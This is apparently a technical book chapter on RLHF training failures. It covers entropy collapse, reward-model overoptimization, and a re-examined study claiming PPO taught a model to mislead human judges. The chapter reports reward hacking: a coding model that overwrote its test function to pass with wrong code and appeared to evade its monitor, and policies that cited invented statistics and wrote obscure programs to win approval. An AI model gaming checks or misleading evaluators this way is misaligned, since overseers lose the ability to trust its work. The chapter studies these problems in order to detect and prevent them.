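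These are 2023 results from one task. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity in early tests, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and the PPO model's outputs were longer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also measures diversity stage by stage, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level and response-level diversity differently.

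Kirk and colleagues tried values of the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 1.0, and higher values gave less diversity and generally worse summaries. This is puzzling because, according to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should bring the policy closer to the supervised model and restore its variety. The policies evidently weren't at the optimum of the objective, but it isn't clear why.

A known-answer run, with every score set to zero, can help find the cause of lost diversity. The best policy is then the reference model itself, so training should leave diversity unchanged. If diversity falls anyway, the reward model can't be the cause, and we should check the KL calculation, the sampling settings and the learning rate.

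### Why entropy tends to fall

The reason entropy usually falls is that training mostly reinforces responses the policy was already likely to give. Consider a simple update that changes each token's logit by a small step η times its advantage. To first order, the change in entropy is

−η × covariance of log p and A

where the covariance is an average over the policy's own choices. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the common token earns 1 more than the rare one, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, the covariance is 0.22, and entropy falls. If the rare token earns 1 more, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises.

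Cui and colleagues (2025) proposed two remedies based on this covariance, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small number of tokens with high covariance, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens, so both leave most of the update unchanged.

PPO's clipping also changes entropy. The upper limit on the probability ratio lowers entropy, and the lower limit raises it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while one at 80% reaches it at 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under certain conditions, that clipping has these effects even when rewards are random, so a fall in entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has learned anything. The result should apply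 to PPO with a critic as well as to GRPO, since both clip in the same way.

### Five attempts to control entropy

Verma describes five versions of a run that trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The run used GRPO, with rewards from programmed rules rather than a learned reward model.

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
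| v2, v3 | Bonus for high entropy | Entropy fell if the bonus was small and exploded if it was large |
| v4 | Higher upper clipping limit | The fall came later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy reached about 0.73, then drifted toward 0.64 |

In v1, responses to the same question became so similar that they often received the same reward. GRPO's advantages are zero when this happens, so learning stalled. PPO's critic avoids this particular problem, but PPO also learns little about responses it never samples.

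An entropy bonus can explode because it pays for any uncertainty, including uncertainty between sensible words and nonsense. With 150,000 possible tokens, choosing completely at random gives an entropy of 11.9, far above that of normal text. The KL penalty differs in an important way, as this identity shows:

−KL = entropy of π + average of log π_ref over the policy's choices

The first term is an entropy bonus. The second penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, by 13.8 for a token with probability one in a million. The KL penalty therefore encourages variety mainly among plausible tokens. This may be why Zheng and colleagues found an entropy bonus harder to tune.

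Verma concludes that no fixed bonus works, but two versions of one run are too few to establish that. Version 5 used Clip-Cov but also kept a raised upper clipping limit of 0.28, so its result can't be attributed to Clip-Cov alone. Verma describes version 5's entropy as a damped oscillation, but the book's overview plot of the five versions has only a few logged values per run, joined by interpolated curves.

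Between steps 500 and 750 of v5, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another while entropy fell. If these figures come from the validation sets of about 36 questions that Verma used during training, the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first set and two more on the second.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers and shows that the entropy level is a poor guide to performance. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard test. In a Clip-Cov run with a model of the same size, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Response length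 and answer format were more useful warnings of this drop than entropy.

### What to log, and when to stop

Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs two entropy metrics that measure different things. "policy/entropy_avg" averages the entropy over the full set of possible tokens during the updates. "objective/entropy" sums −log p over the sampled tokens of each response, so it grows with length. If responses grow from 50 to 100 tokens while the average entropy per token halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the total stays at 40. "objective/entropy" could therefore stay flat during the kind of pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw.

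Reasonable measurements are average token entropy, response length, the share of responses that end properly, both kinds of KL, and a histogram of scores. At regular intervals, the program should also sample 16 responses to each of 50 fixed prompts, using the same temperature each time. That is 800 responses, or about a batch and a half in the 2024 summarization study. Half the prompts should have many good answers and half only one. Reading some of the responses side by side will reveal repeated openings or phrases that may not show up in a diversity score.

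The starting model's entropy is a better baseline than any universal level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, for example, takes one of its thresholds from the model's entropy before training, which was 0.3657 on 1,000 training prompts. Verma's v5 settled at more than three times the entropy at which v1 began, and some of Verma's other runs improved while their entropy was low.

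A fall in entropy should not stop a run by itself. If responses to the open-ended prompts are still varied and an independent judge's ratings are rising, training can continue. It is time to pause and save a checkpoint in any of these cases:

- Responses to open-ended prompts have become near copies, and the application needs variety.
- The reward keeps rising, but the judge's ratings have stopped rising or begun to fall.
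- In GRPO, most groups have identical rewards although many answers are still wrong.
- Entropy is rising quickly while the reward falls and the samples become incoherent.

After pausing a run, the formula for the best policy can help decide what to change. If the lost responses scored clearly lower than the surviving ones, the objective favored the narrowing, and the remedy is a larger β or a different reward. If they scored about the same, the policy has narrowed more than the objective requires, and it is better to check the learning rate, the clipping limits and the code.

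## Reward hacking: the score rises and quality falls

Reward hacking means raising the score through features that the designers did not want to reward, such as extra length that adds no information. It often occurs with overoptimization, in which quality falls while the score keeps rising. But it can also occur without overoptimization, as when a policy learns to pad its answers while they still improve overall.

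The score can rise while quality falls even without a bug. PPO favors responses that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Among responses that score 4 points above average, true quality is on average only 2 points above, because half the variance in the scores comes from error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this kind of calculation to explain why quality rises less than the score.

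The calculation doesn't explain why quality would fall, since a response scoring 6 would still be better on average than one scoring 4. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that more length is always good, because labelers never compared answers long enough to correct it.

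### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout many PPO runs would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, the "gold" model, and used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Most runs had no KL penalty.

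The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The KL is measured from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

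d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d*

The gain falls back to zero at e × d*, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Here are two made-up examples with a = 1.

| | b = 0.40 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 20 | 41 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| KL where the gain is back to zero | 148 | 303 |

Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks came later and were higher. In the example, reducing b by an eighth doubles the KL at the peak, so borrowing a KL limit from another project would be risky. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the first few updates.

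A six-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one. The number of comparisons used to train the proxy mattered more. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It improved the gold score, and overoptimized, at a much lower KL than PPO did. With n = 1,000, its KL is about 5.9. A safe KL limit for one method therefore doesn't apply to the other.

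### Which parts of the result have held up

Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall under PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from a different model family. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found it with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), including when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

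The exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same general pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

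Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe neatly. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. A larger budget helps only until it reaches about log M. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times the data would justify about 25% more KL and raise the best gain by 12%. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted the formula closely, but they tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the starting policy's responses. The logarithm may carry over to PPO, but the KL values probably don't.

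These gold models and judges are all language models too, so they may share errors with the proxies. They also can't show the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want.

### The two failed 1B runs

A real example comes from Huang and colleagues' summarization study, where two of the four runs with the one-billion-parameter model failed. The KL from the supervised model reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the probability of each sampled token was, on a geometric average, at least 2.6 and 5 times what it was under the supervised model, respectively.

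With β at 0.05, the penalty was about 2.5 points in one run and 4.25 in the other. Both runs still ended with a higher total reward than the others, so their scores must have risen by more than enough to offset the penalty. On the validation comparisons, scores from reward models of this size had a standard deviation of only about 1.7.

PPO had done what the objective asked, but the summaries won less than 20% of their comparisons and contained strings like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

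The reward model is still the most likely cause. It agreed with labelers only six percentage points less often than the largest model did, but it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. Checking it against GPT-3.5 before PPO therefore revealed a problem that its agreement with labelers had mostly hidden. However, the 40% figure and the lost comparisons are not independent evidence, because both depend on GPT-3.5's judgments. The joined-up words are stronger evidence, since no labeler would want them.

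It's harder to explain why the other two seeds succeeded. Each seed appears to have had its own supervised model, reward model and PPO run, so the failures could come from worse reward models or from chance during PPO. One could test this by taking a reward model from a failed run and one from a successful run, then training several policies against each, all starting from the same supervised model. If only the first group fails, the reward model is the cause.

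### Checking the reward model before PPO

The first check is to measure accuracy separately on different groups of comparisons. The one-billion-parameter reward model did no better than chance on one batch of validation data but reached 77.1% on another, where the largest model reached 74.5%. An overall accuracy of 63% describes neither batch well. It makes sense to group held-out comparisons by topic, length and the model that wrote the responses, and to focus mainly on the groups whose responses resemble what the policy will write.

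Accuracy should also be higher when labelers were more certain. Huang and colleagues were surprised that their largest reward model reached 79.5% accuracy at level 1 of the labelers' confidence scale and 76.5% at level 9, but only 58–59% at levels 4 and 6. The scale probably runs from "the first summary is much better" to "the second is much better", with 5 as a tie. The results contain no level 5, which fits this reading. If so, a sound reward model should produce this pattern.

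We can also check the reward model's calibration. Under the formula used to train it, a response that scores 2 points higher should be preferred 88% of the time. We can sort held-out pairs by score gap and compare this prediction with how often labelers actually preferred the higher-scoring response. If they did so only 70% of the time at a gap of 2, the gap should have been 0.85, so the scores are 2.4 times too spread out. The KL penalty is then 2.4 times weaker than the labelers' choices support. In Huang and colleagues' models, accuracy rose with the gap but did not match the ideal curve.

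Good results on these checks don't guarantee a good policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gold-score gain its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, which may have made the results more variable than in ordinary RLHF.

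For PPO, the most informative test pairs paired a top-ranked response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy toward top-ranked responses. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative.

Public benchmarks are a weaker guide to PPO results. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models from the same model family as the policy scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from a different family, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but gave worse results in PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that benchmark was a much worse predictor of training results than accuracy on the training prompts themselves.

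Training can also be slow with an accurate reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the time needed to improve grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller thus raises this lower bound tenfold. Their experiments used GRPO and RLOO, and PPO's whitening may change the numbers. Still, sampling several responses per prompt before training and measuring the spread of their scores takes little compute. A tiny spread would explain a flat reward curve without any reward hacking.

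### Length and style

Some errors are predictable enough to test for directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people, four reward models and three language-model judges evaluated each pair of responses.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and for jargon and vagueness they did so more than half the time. A preference for a style is evidence of a fault only if people don't share it. The models chose list-formatted responses in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists nearly as much, so this preference was mostly accurate.

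The training data may explain part of the problem. When only one of two responses contained jargon, labelers chose that response 54.4% of the time. A reward model can exaggerate this slight preference, and PPO can exaggerate it further, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies to test PPO's effect.

After the reward models were retrained with extra examples in which the exaggerated response loses, their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on agreement with the user, because the new examples pushed the models too far in the other direction. It is best to correct only the biases that a test has found.

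Length also complicates evaluating the policy. In Huang and colleagues' study, PPO models wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and longer summaries won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Either GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or longer summaries contain more of what people want. When they compared summaries of similar length, the PPO models still won at every length, so length did not account for the whole improvement.

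The same comparison showed that, at equal summary lengths, the models performed about the same with or without reward whitening. Whitening had seemed to make them worse because their win rate fell, but it had also made their summaries shorter. Reports of win rates should therefore always include average length and a comparison at matched lengths.

### Noticing reward hacking during a run

Common ways to catch reward hacking are asking an independent judge, setting a KL budget, reading samples, and comparing the scores of several reward models. Two examples suggest that these methods catch different problems.

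| Method | Joined-up words, as in the failed 1B runs | Padding with extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Yes | Not reliably if the judge also likes length |
| KL budget | Yes, if the limit is below 50 | Probably not |
| Reading samples | Yes, at once | Only beside earlier samples |
| Several reward models | Probably | Probably not, if they learned from the same comparisons |

Of the four, only an independent judge measures quality. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a 10-point drop is easy to detect but a 2-point drop is not. A language-model judge may share the reward model's biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language-model judges chose the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Human ratings on a smaller sample help, although researchers dispute whether RLHF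 can also teach a policy to mislead human raters.

A KL budget adds almost no overhead, but the KL doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Suppose the reference model would end an answer at some point with a probability of 90%, and the policy lowers this to 10%. The KL at that token is 1.76, which gives a penalty of 0.09 points at β = 0.05. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could easily add more than that for another sentence.

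The KL can return to normal after a failure. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a model trained to write 20-character summaries instead filled its responses with numbers up to the length limit. All the responses to a prompt then had the same reward, so GRPO had only the KL penalty left to reduce, and the KL fell back to about 0.05 and stayed there. Despite the title, this isn't reward hacking as defined here, because such long responses get a very low score. Either the reward curve or a single sample would have revealed the problem.

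Comparing several reward models helps detect reward hacking when their errors differ. If four score a response at about 2 and the fifth scores it at 5, the fifth is probably wrong. Logging the average disagreement on each batch can show that the policy has started producing text unlike the reward models' training data.

### KL penalties and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score leveled off sooner, but at any given KL it was no better than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty can still be useful for stopping a run near its peak gold score, before overoptimization lowers the score.

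Coste and colleagues measured the cost. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 44-million-parameter reward models, with 25% of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a β of 0.2 and noticeably lowered the final gold score. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds and combined the scores in three ways:

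- The mean.
- The lowest score.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The scores 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.0 have a mean of 2.64, so the policy still gains from the one inflated score. Taking the lowest score gives 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.94.

Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.01, they prevented it with no visible loss in performance, while averaging the reward models' scores required a β of 0.1. Scoring with five reward models takes five times as much compute as scoring with one, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports similar gold scores from a single model with several output layers.

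This setup probably favors ensembles, because randomly flipped labels cause errors that vary from one reward model to the next. If the original labels were biased toward longer answers, all five reward models would learn that bias, and even their lowest score for a long answer would be inflated.

### Shaping the reward

Another approach is to make very high scores worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

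σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a labeler would prefer the policy's response. Moving from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, but moving from 5 to 6 points raises it by only 0.004. The policy therefore has little reason to pursue extreme scores, which are the least trustworthy.

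The comparison of a method called PAR with several others used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO for one epoch. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses against those of the supervised model, with a correction for length.

| Method | Win rate | Length relative to supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clip scores to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3.4 |
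| Separate length from quality in the reward model (ODIN) | 0% | 4.1 |
| Average the weights of several reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescale scores to between 0 and 1 (Minmax) | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The method designed to remove length bias produced the longest responses. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the policy's scores.

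Plain PPO did so badly here that almost any effective limit would look good in comparison. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved plain PPO's win rate, but the benchmark comparison doesn't include that stronger version, or plain PPO stopped at its best checkpoint. PAR and Minmax differ much less from each other than either does from plain PPO.

Some of PAR's benefit may come from a steadier critic. Very large rewards are hard for a critic to predict, and the critic's loss was much more stable with PAR. The improvement was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, so plain PPO's failure may have been partly due to instability. PAR also doesn't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so an overrated response that outscored a better one still does, but by a smaller margin.

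### A reward that climbed for 1,302 steps

Reward hacking can happen without a learned reward model. Another of Verma's GRPO-style runs with the search agent used a handwritten reward that added points for a correct answer and for using the retrieved text, and subtracted points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

In the run Verma describes, reward and accuracy rose together at first, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept climbing until step 1,302. At step 500, about 26.8% of answers on separate test questions exactly matched the reference answer. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but only 19.9% of answers matched. The run broke down at step 1,302, with responses growing to the length limit. Doubling the limit only postponed the breakdown to step 1,416.

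The agent could earn points for good search habits whether or not its answer was right, and these points were easier to get. Verma's remedy was to multiply them by a gate:

reward = F + F × σ(F) × (points for search habits)

Here F measures how much the answer's words overlap with the reference answer's. The gate F × σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

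But the gate also covers the deductions for excessive searching, so the agent is no longer penalized for them when its answer is completely wrong. The fix also needs a reference answer, which open-ended RLHF tasks don't have. The second breakdown shows that the length limit wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't prove that the form of the reward was. Running the old and new rewards with several seeds each would be better evidence.

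### Penalizing hacks that a monitor detects

*Steering RL Training* compared several interventions on a deliberate loophole. The study used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where the model's code could replace the function that tested it. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of cases. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it to pass with wrong code 79% of the time.

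A monitor then looked for hacked responses. The program either subtracted a penalty from their rewards or left them out of the update (the study calls this "screening"). The study ran each version with three seeds.

| Intervention | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% |
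| Penalty, monitor reading the model's internal activity | 0% |

The 15% is an average over three runs, one of which learned to hack. Most runs in the study either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with a rate of 40–60%, so testing an intervention with a single seed could have been misleading. The monitor in the last row was right only about 80% of the time during training, so overall accuracy did not determine how well a penalty worked.

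Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a caught hack loses 1 point, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks. A hack then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, which is still more than a wrong answer earns. Training can therefore reinforce hacking on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. A penalty of 2 would lower the average to −0.8, but it would also punish honest answers more heavily when the monitor flagged them by mistake. Inaccurate monitors already reduced the model's programming ability, and penalties did slightly more harm than screening.

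Another intervention, inoculation prompting, uses an instruction that permits the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removes it afterward. The aim is to make the model associate hacking with the instruction. The protection was partial and varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt also reduced programming performance the most.

These results should partly apply to PPO, where a penalty can be added to the reward in the same way. PPO's critic might help assign the penalty to the right tokens, but nobody tested that here. A hack is also much easier to define when a program can check the answer than when the fault is flattery or padding.

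A model can also learn to exploit the monitor. In runs where the model learned to hack the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, responses grew unusually long, and the language-model monitor was known to be less accurate on long responses. There were too few such runs to show that training had specifically favored responses that escaped detection. One precaution is to keep a second check out of the reward and compare its results with the monitor's on a sample of responses throughout the run.

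## A disputed finding: did training teach a model to mislead?

Some reward hacking is easy for people to spot, like the joined-up words in Huang and colleagues' failed runs. More worryingly, a policy might learn to fool the people who check its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary PPO training had this effect. (This is not the Wen whose group compared ten reward models in the previous section.) The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup probably explained much of the result. They had reproduced the original training curves but interpreted them differently.

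### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with checkable answers. The first came from *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task was to write programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

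They trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO against three different rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the reading questions learned from people's judgments of whether an argued answer was right. The judgments came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.
- A general reward model for the same questions learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
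- The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward was meant to imitate them.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

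Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but people approved the outputs more often. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
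| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per setting, so a rise of 24 points is roughly 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Each reading question had only two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer, and the difference in approval must come from their arguments.

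After PPO, some of the model's arguments cited invented statistics. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. They took this as evidence that their implementation worked. The result suggests that PPO could improve a reward it was given, but the control used no learned reward model, so it could not reveal a fault in the reward models' inputs.

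The paper distinguishes its result from earlier studies in which researchers prompted or trained a model to deceive. It attributes the misleading behavior to "standard, innocuous practices", the claim that Chandna and colleagues dispute.

### From a count of letters to the cause

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the reading task with the general reward model. As in the paper, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

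They then counted the letters in the answers and found that each trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The accuracy curve couldn't show this, because if the correct answers are split evenly between the letters, a policy that always answers B scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

The next check showed that the starting model, the pre-PPO checkpoint supplied with the original code, already answered B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known this. PPO was therefore not the only source of the bias. A policy that learns to read the stories should lose such a bias, so it was still unclear why training had not corrected it.

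A possible answer was in the code, which cut each story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The model, Llama 2, could take at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code's limit was 8.5 times smaller. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for 86–88% of questions. It was a reasonable judge, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

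We can estimate the best accuracy the policy could have reached. If it could answer 12% of the questions and had to guess on the other 88%, the ceiling is

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56

The original accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so a policy that had learned everything available to it would have been hard to distinguish from one that had learned nothing. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because the wording of a question can give hints. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and two options were right 60% of the time, though language models were right only 48% of the time.

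Given this calculation, an improvement of a few points in Wen and colleagues' control run would fit a ceiling of 56%. A much larger improvement would mean that the shortened stories were more useful than GPT-4o judged them to be.

The last discovery was that the reward models never received the story. Their input was the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention this. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

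On most questions, therefore, the policy could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not check it. Even a bug-free implementation of PPO would still raise the reward by making the argument sound better.

### Testing whether the inputs arrive

Truncating a prompt doesn't cause an error, because the shortened prompt is still valid. The log-probabilities, advantages and clipping can all be correct for the remaining text, so their unit tests pass.

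Chandna and colleagues tested whether the original 384-token limit cut off problem descriptions in the programming task. They added an end marker to each description, applied the limit, and found the marker missing from 30–35% of problems. The policy's output was also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The researchers would still be surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

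The same test works for any PPO project. The marker has to appear in the text that the policy, the critic and the reward model each receive, so the test should decode the token IDs just before each model processes them. Logging the share of prompts that the program shortens is also useful.

Another test is to keep the question and argument fixed and replace the story with one in which the other answer is correct. If the reward model's score doesn't change at all, the model isn't receiving the story. If the score changes in the wrong direction, the model receives the story but uses it badly.

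Inputs have gone missing in other experiments too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a pilot run in which part of the reward was supposed to check whether the model obeyed an instruction about which language to use. The instruction never reached the reward function, so that part was always zero, and the run became a different experiment without any warning. The training program now won't start if the data contain no such instructions, and it checks afterward that they reached the reward function.

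### The rerun with whole stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general reward model experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which has room for the full stories. They gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, and told the policy to reason before choosing an answer instead of afterward. The reward rose, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. If the policy guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, 72% accuracy means it knew the answer to 44% of the questions.

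In a training curve from the same setup, accuracy rises from 36% to 70%. With two options, 36% is well below chance, probably because many early responses contained no usable answer. Part of the rise would then come from learning the format, so the comparison with 49% is safer.

An ablation restored the original truncation, and again withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes.

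| Run | Story | Model and prompt | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Cut for policy, absent for reward model | Llama 2, answer first | About 52% to 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Cut for policy, absent for reward model | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Near chance | No |
| Full rerun | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 49% to 72% | No |

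The last two rows are good evidence that the missing text kept the policy from learning to answer correctly, but much weaker evidence that it caused reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, but in their ablation the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing. Something else they changed must have removed the hacking, or the original fall was small enough to be noise.

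Several changes besides the new model and the order of reasoning and answer could explain the result. The learning rate and the KL penalty were also retuned, and either can affect reward hacking. The new prompts also describe a check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. If the ablation kept this check, the reward model could have penalized invented quotations without seeing the story.

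Their test for reward hacking also suits this task poorly. They look for accuracy that falls while the reward rises, but when a policy starts near 50% on questions it cannot answer, its accuracy has little room to fall. Under the broader definition, a policy is reward hacking if it earns more reward only by sounding more convincing, even if its accuracy stays flat.

The rerun covered one of the three settings. Nobody repeated the human study or the setting that produced the paper's headline figure of 24.1 points. That setting used the task-specific reward model, although that model also lacked the story. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively than before for its wrong answers, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

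### The reply

A December 2025 version of the re-examination includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say truncation is common in popular training libraries, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also point out that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deception or explicitly rewarded it. In their view, a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, and intent is a matter of degree.

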